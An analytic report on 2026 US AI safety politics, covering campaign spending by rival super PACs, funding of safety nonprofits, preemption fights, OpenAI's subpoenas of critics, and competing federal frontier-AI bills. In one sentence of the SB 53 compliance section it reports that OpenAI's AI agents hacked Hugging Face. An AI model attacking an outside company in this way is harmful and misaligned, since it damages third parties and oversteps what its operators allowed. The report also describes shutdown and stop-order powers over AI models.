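Public First, which wanted more regulation, was well funded in 2026. By its own figures, it spent more than $63 million on the elections, while its opponent, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But much of Public First's money came from a frontier developer, so the spending was partly a contest between rival AI companies and their investors.

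### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, as its first major target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan, and spent about $8 million against him. Newsday reported before the vote that Bores had complained the spending would deter other lawmakers. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026.

Spending came to about $17 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores, so the totals don't support the claim that AI companies bought the result. Public First spent $15 million for Bores, and a group founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million more. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher was also the choice of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler,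 so he might have won without Leading the Future's help. Axios also doubted, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that the result would scare future candidates away from supporting AI safety.

Leading the Future lost donations from two backers because of the victory. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

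### The results in November

When NDTV Profit reported on the November results, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still undecided, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These success rates are weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both groups also largely stayed out of the general election. Leading the Future's network did intervene late for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost a seat her party normally wins easily.

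Campaign spending did not guarantee a candidate's later support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. He then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House. Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to TechCrunch figures in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First relied heavily on money from Anthropic, the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Wiener had finished the bill before this election, so the donation is not evidence that Anthropic bought any of its clauses. But other legislators may notice that writing an AI safety law can attract this kind of help, and how much Leading the Future spent against Bores.

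### Where the nonprofits get their money

Ball wrote in August 2024 that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That money went to the charity, which also does research, and not to the Action Fund that sponsored SB 1047, so the $10 million should not be treated as the campaign's budget. A charity may legally give limited sums to a lobbying group, and its tax return would list any such grant.

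Donations are usually easiest to trace from the donor's side. Private foundations have to list their grants in their tax returns, whereas the public copies of nonprofits' returns generally leave out donors' names. A search for donors to Encode and Economic Security California Action should include Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder that funds work on technology and the economy. Donations from wealthy individuals are harder to trace because they can give directly rather than through a foundation that publishes its grants.

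### Did a few donors manufacture a movement?

Ball argued that one community supplied both the money and the ideas. When ChatGPT made AI a political issue in late 2022, he argued, nearly all the groups working on AI policy had staff and funding from the effective altruism movement. He said these groups had neutral, official-sounding names, and legislators who knew little about the subject looked to them for guidance. He contrasted the US Senate, which invited more than 150 people with different views to its AI forums, with California's legislature, which he said heard from a single network whose members mostly reinforced one another's beliefs. He added that people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it.

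Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" when shown a list of effective altruist groups that supported SB 1047, including some that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had funded.

The groups mostly replied by defending the bill. Goldman quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice as saying it tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". Neither reply addresses the concentration of funding. Transformer pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI while claiming to speak for "the little guy". This is a fair criticism of the opponents, but it doesn't address Ball's argument either.

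Ball is right that donors gave the safety groups a head start. Partly because of that money, the groups had staff who could help with a technical bill in 2023, when few others were interested. But his theory fits some supporters much better than others. Economic Security California Action cared mainly about corporate power and public computing, and the unions that backed SB 1047 had their own reasons to distrust technology companies. The bill also needed votes from legislators who did not depend on these donors.

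Public concern about AI is also much wider than the network Ball described. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Many were worried about data centres or inequality, so the poll does not show that they shared the donors' fear of catastrophe. The donors built the organisations that turned that fear into bills, but they did not create the public's wider unease.

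### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some of the donors also had a financial interest in a frontier developer. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz as a participant. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of Open Philanthropy's two main funders. A donor with shares in Anthropic could benefit from a law that suited Anthropic better than its competitors, even if he donated for other reasons.

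The best evidence of whether the nonprofits followed Anthropic's instructions comes from cases where the two disagreed. In 2024 the sponsors of SB 1047 campaigned for a bill that would have created a new state agency and allowed penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic opposed both provisions, so the sponsors were evidently not following its instructions. SB 53 is a weaker test because the sponsors and Anthropic supported the same final text. The sponsors may have accepted its weaker terms to avoid another veto, to keep Anthropic's support, or both.

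A nonprofit that is independent of companies may still rely on one large donor, which gives it reason to avoid positions the donor would dislike. Grant records cannot show which positions it avoided. The groups could address some of these doubts by publishing the names of their largest donors and those donors' investments in AI. OpenAI has tried to force some disclosure by sending subpoenas to several nonprofits.

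### What a payment can prove

A filing can prove that a company paid someone to lobby on a bill, or that a donor funded a group before that group sponsored a bill. Filings are also good evidence of effort to influence legislation, especially when spending suddenly rises. A payment can show that someone had an opportunity to speak to an official, but not what they discussed.

Some payments made around the time of these bills reveal less than their timing suggests. In June 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Google gave $10,000 to a nonprofit at Wiener's request. Trade associations that Google belonged to continued to oppose the bill, so the gift is poor evidence of a bargain. On 13 September 2024, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, which was awaiting Newsom's decision. Meta's donations to 20 legislators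 in August 2025 came before the final votes on SB 53, which makes the timing more suspicious, but they still do not show that Meta was trying to influence a particular clause or even a particular bill.

Statistics on lobbying success have a similar weakness. CalMatters found that corporate lobbying succeeded about 60% of the time in the 2023–24 session, but it counted a bill's supporters as successful if the bill passed the legislature, even if the governor later vetoed it. SB 1047 therefore counts as a win for its sponsors and a loss for Google, although the governor vetoed it.

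A researcher needs the dated requests and drafts that trace a bill's text to connect a payment to a clause. A lobbying report can help locate these documents by showing which organisations worked on the bill in a given quarter, including some that never sent the committee a public letter.

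## Defending state laws and shaping federal bills

After a governor signs a state AI law, Congress can still override it with a federal law (preemption), and the federal government or a company can challenge it in court. Even a law that survives may have little effect if nobody checks whether developers obey it. The nonprofits behind SB 53 therefore had to defend it in Washington and monitor developers' compliance.

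### Two attempts in Congress

In spring 2025, when SB 53 did not yet contain any safety rules, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the federal budget bill. The text, quoted in Hung (2026), would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It would have suspended state AI laws whatever they required, and Congress offered no federal rules to replace them. As Hung points out, this went much further than settling conflicts between state and federal rules.

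Common Sense Media's coalition of 77 organisations campaigned against the ban, and 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to drop it. The frontier developers were divided. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield developers from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

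The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban, but fewer senators disliked the idea than the vote suggests. A deal to shorten the ban to five years had just collapsed, and some senators who had wanted a ban, including Ted Cruz, then voted to remove it.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes reports of 17 November that House Republican leaders might add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. President Trump promoted the idea the next day. Because Congress passes this bill every year, members who opposed preemption would have found it hard to vote against it.

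The trade association CCIA argued for preemption on economic grounds the same month. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the more liberal Center for American Progress, which published Alvarez's report, both opposed the plan. Congress passed the defence bill in December without preemption.

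### The executive order and the states

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The broadband programme is worth $42.5 billion in total, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The technology industry welcomed the order. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over it, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected.

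Alan Butler, who runs the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces his group's objections through the next year. EPIC opposed both the White House's March 2026 request to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement, in July, that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

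Colorado changed its law before any court could rule on these arguments. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had each sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had wanted the original law revised ever since he signed it.

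The clearest case of federal pressure on a frontier safety bill comes from Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286. The bill used SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and its deadline for reporting incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The executive order alone had not stopped the bill, but it died in the senate after this letter.

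After the bill's defeat, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the last weeks of the campaign for SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics. It issued the subpoenas as part of Musk's lawsuit against it over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief in that case opposing the restructuring.

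Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, described his subpoena from OpenAI publicly in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home during dinner. OpenAI asked for his private communications about the bill, including messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. In a separate subpoena to Encode, it asked about the group's funders and any contact with Musk. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had also criticised OpenAI's restructuring, said the company wanted to know everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

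Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were routine when an outside group joined a lawsuit. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

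Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, so the suspicion was not absurd. But Kwon's explanation is a much weaker justification for requesting messages about SB 53, since the lawsuit was about OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior employee at OpenAI, also publicly criticised the subpoenas.

According to Calvin, Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and OpenAI never responded to the objection. The messages would have been strong evidence of who shaped SB 53, but OpenAI, which the bill would regulate, had no obvious right to see them while legislators were still debating it.

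### Checking compliance with SB 53

SB 53's duties for developers began on 1 January 2026. Outsiders can compare what a company promised in its published safety framework with what it reports when it releases a model. The Midas Project did this in February:

1. OpenAI's framework listed extra safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. They applied to models with "High" cyber capability.
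2. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High.
3. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place, and had therefore broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework.
4. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

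The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint shows how an outside group can use SB 53 but does not establish whether OpenAI broke the law. It also shows a weakness of letting companies write their own rules, since vague ones are harder to enforce.

Outsiders can learn much less about safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports in confidence and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this, because the law leaves out most incidents that injure nobody.

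By September, some of SB 53's sponsors were saying that such transparency was not enough. Encode and the Secure AI Project signed a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), stating that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies were following their own safety commitments. Providing that insight was one of SB 53's main purposes. Groups asking for a federal law have a reason to play down what state laws have achieved, but their complaint is consistent with the limits on incident reporting.

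### Which federal texts exist

Several federal proposals circulated in 2026, but only some were public bills. The table gives their status in early December.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Stage | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Discussion draft of 4 June, later split into separate bills | Full text |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and Trahan | Introduced on 23 July | Full text |
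| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Announced on 19 November | Section-by-section summary |
| Senate bill | John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Under negotiation in September | Accounts from mostly unnamed sources |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Announced on 19 November | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Shared privately with members of Congress by early November | A law firm's summary |

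Members of Congress also introduced narrower bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would make developers keep a way to shut down their systems. SB 1047 had a similar requirement.

None of the main proposals had become law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He also talked about combining it with other AI bills for a vote in December.

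### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its vocabulary from SB 53. It uses the same computing and catastrophe thresholds and repeats SB 53's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own, including theft by false pretence. Unlike SB 53, it also covers a model that helps a person with a cyber weapon.

Duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

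- Every developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to meet minimum requirements set by a new official in the Commerce Department, and an independent auditor checks compliance every year.
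- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The last check goes well beyond the Illinois audits, because a developer could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail. Precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion could pass despite a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected damage is $50 billion. A very profitable model might therefore pass even if it is very dangerous. Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably, either.

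The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model before it does any harm:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
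3. A final order requires a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the bill would also protect developers from less predictable government powers by barring every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

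### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its chief executive told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

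In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article from a legal research nonprofit, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. In June, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, wrote to Congress asking it to remove the override. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

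The FRONTIER Act's override was narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, and these areas are the core of all three laws. SB 53's whistleblower protections and CalCompute fall outside these areas and would probably survive. Much of California's system for registering auditors might survive too, since most of its rules apply to auditors rather than developers. State attorneys general could also enforce parts of the federal law.

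On 19 November Trahan reversed the override. Her new version would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws survive. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might continue without him.

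A federal minimum standard can be hard to apply when a state law is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. For example, SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than a 72-hour one, but a state might define more events as incidents. Trahan had not published the full text, so it was unclear whether courts would compare whole laws or single clauses.

### What the nonprofits and the companies asked for

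The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published on 16 September had 20 organisations as signatories. They included three of the groups that had sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53 and the national counterpart of the fourth, Economic Security California Action. They asked the Senate for three things above all:

- binding safety standards set by the government, not by companies
- compulsory, independent evaluation of advanced models, including before companies use them internally
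- freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

They called these the minimum they expected from a federal law. The three main groups behind California's laws were now asking for much more than they had won in SB 53.

Anthropic's proposal overlaps with theirs on outside evaluation but not on state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

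Anthropic's draft would also make it harder for the government to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order to stop a model, which the developer could then challenge in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal judge, and could do so only when there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe. Amodei's June essay had suggested a broader power to block models that failed their tests. The draft is closer to Anthropic's 2024 position on SB 1047.

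OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition for selling AI to the government. The institute objected that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. The same problem could affect the FRONTIER Act, which would give officials only 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers.

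The Senate negotiators were considering a different approach, a "duty of care" similar to the one in SB 1047. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof and send government auditors to test models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the senators disagreed about who should run the tests.

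| | Nonprofits' letter | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Senate talks | SAFE AI outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Government sets them | Developers publish safety plans | Developers write frameworks that meet government minimums | Reasonable steps, not yet defined | Frameworks with government oversight |
| Outside checks | Compulsory and independent | Registered evaluators | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Government auditors | Outside review |
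| Stopping a dangerous model | No specific request | A judge decides | Commerce orders it, then courts can review | Government can block a release, and the developer can go to court | Emergency power |
| Incident reports | No specific request | Required | Required | Not reported | Required |
| Stricter state laws | Survive | Overridden in three areas | Overridden in three areas | Blocked for certain risks | Survive |

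The table shows wide support for outside checks. Congressman Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The main disputes were over who decides what is safe enough and whether states can go further.

### Whose ideas reached the drafts

State laws clearly influenced the FRONTIER Act, because much of SB 53's unusual wording reappears in it. SB 53's Californian sponsors therefore had indirect influence on the federal bill, as did the companies and trade associations that narrowed SB 53. The federal bill departs from SB 53 on the deadline for reporting incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft gave developers 15 days and the July bill 72 hours. The RAISE Act and SB 1047 used the shorter deadline, but there is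 no public account of who asked for it in the federal bill.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble the scheme that the nonprofit Fathom proposed in California's SB 813. In both, a private body submits its own plan for assessing developers, and a public official decides whether to approve it. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised this part of the bill for avoiding detailed technical standards that would soon become outdated. Fathom originally wanted to protect certified developers from lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers. The two proposals probably share an idea, but their resemblance is only weak evidence that Fathom supplied the text.

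Anthropic's influence is also hard to establish. Its draft and the FRONTIER Act share the 72-hour warning, the same three areas of preemption and the rule that only the Commerce Department may act against a model. Anthropic published the framework behind its draft in June, before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. But it had shared the full draft with Congress by early November, so it may have copied some of these provisions from the bill. There is also a smaller similarity to Anthropic's position in 2024, when it wanted California officials to be able to raise SB 1047's computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

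The nonprofits have a stronger claim to have influenced how the federal proposals treat state laws. They asked for stricter state laws to remain in force, and two months later Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI outline both provided for it. Rep. Sara Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But state legislators had made the same demand in June, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress by the time Trahan changed course. The election was probably the main reason for her change, since she no longer needed a Republican co-author to get a bill through the House.

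Academics are less visible here, apart from Geoffrey Hinton, who briefed members of Congress in September. None of the five individual signers of the September letter signed as a professor, and no public account credits a university researcher with a clause of the federal bills. Beyer said he, Jacobs and Maloy were still asking experts for advice on the text of the SAFE AI Act, so scientists may still have more influence on that bill.

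If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it lapses in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. Any law will therefore need Republican votes, and one concession Democrats could offer in return is an override of state laws.
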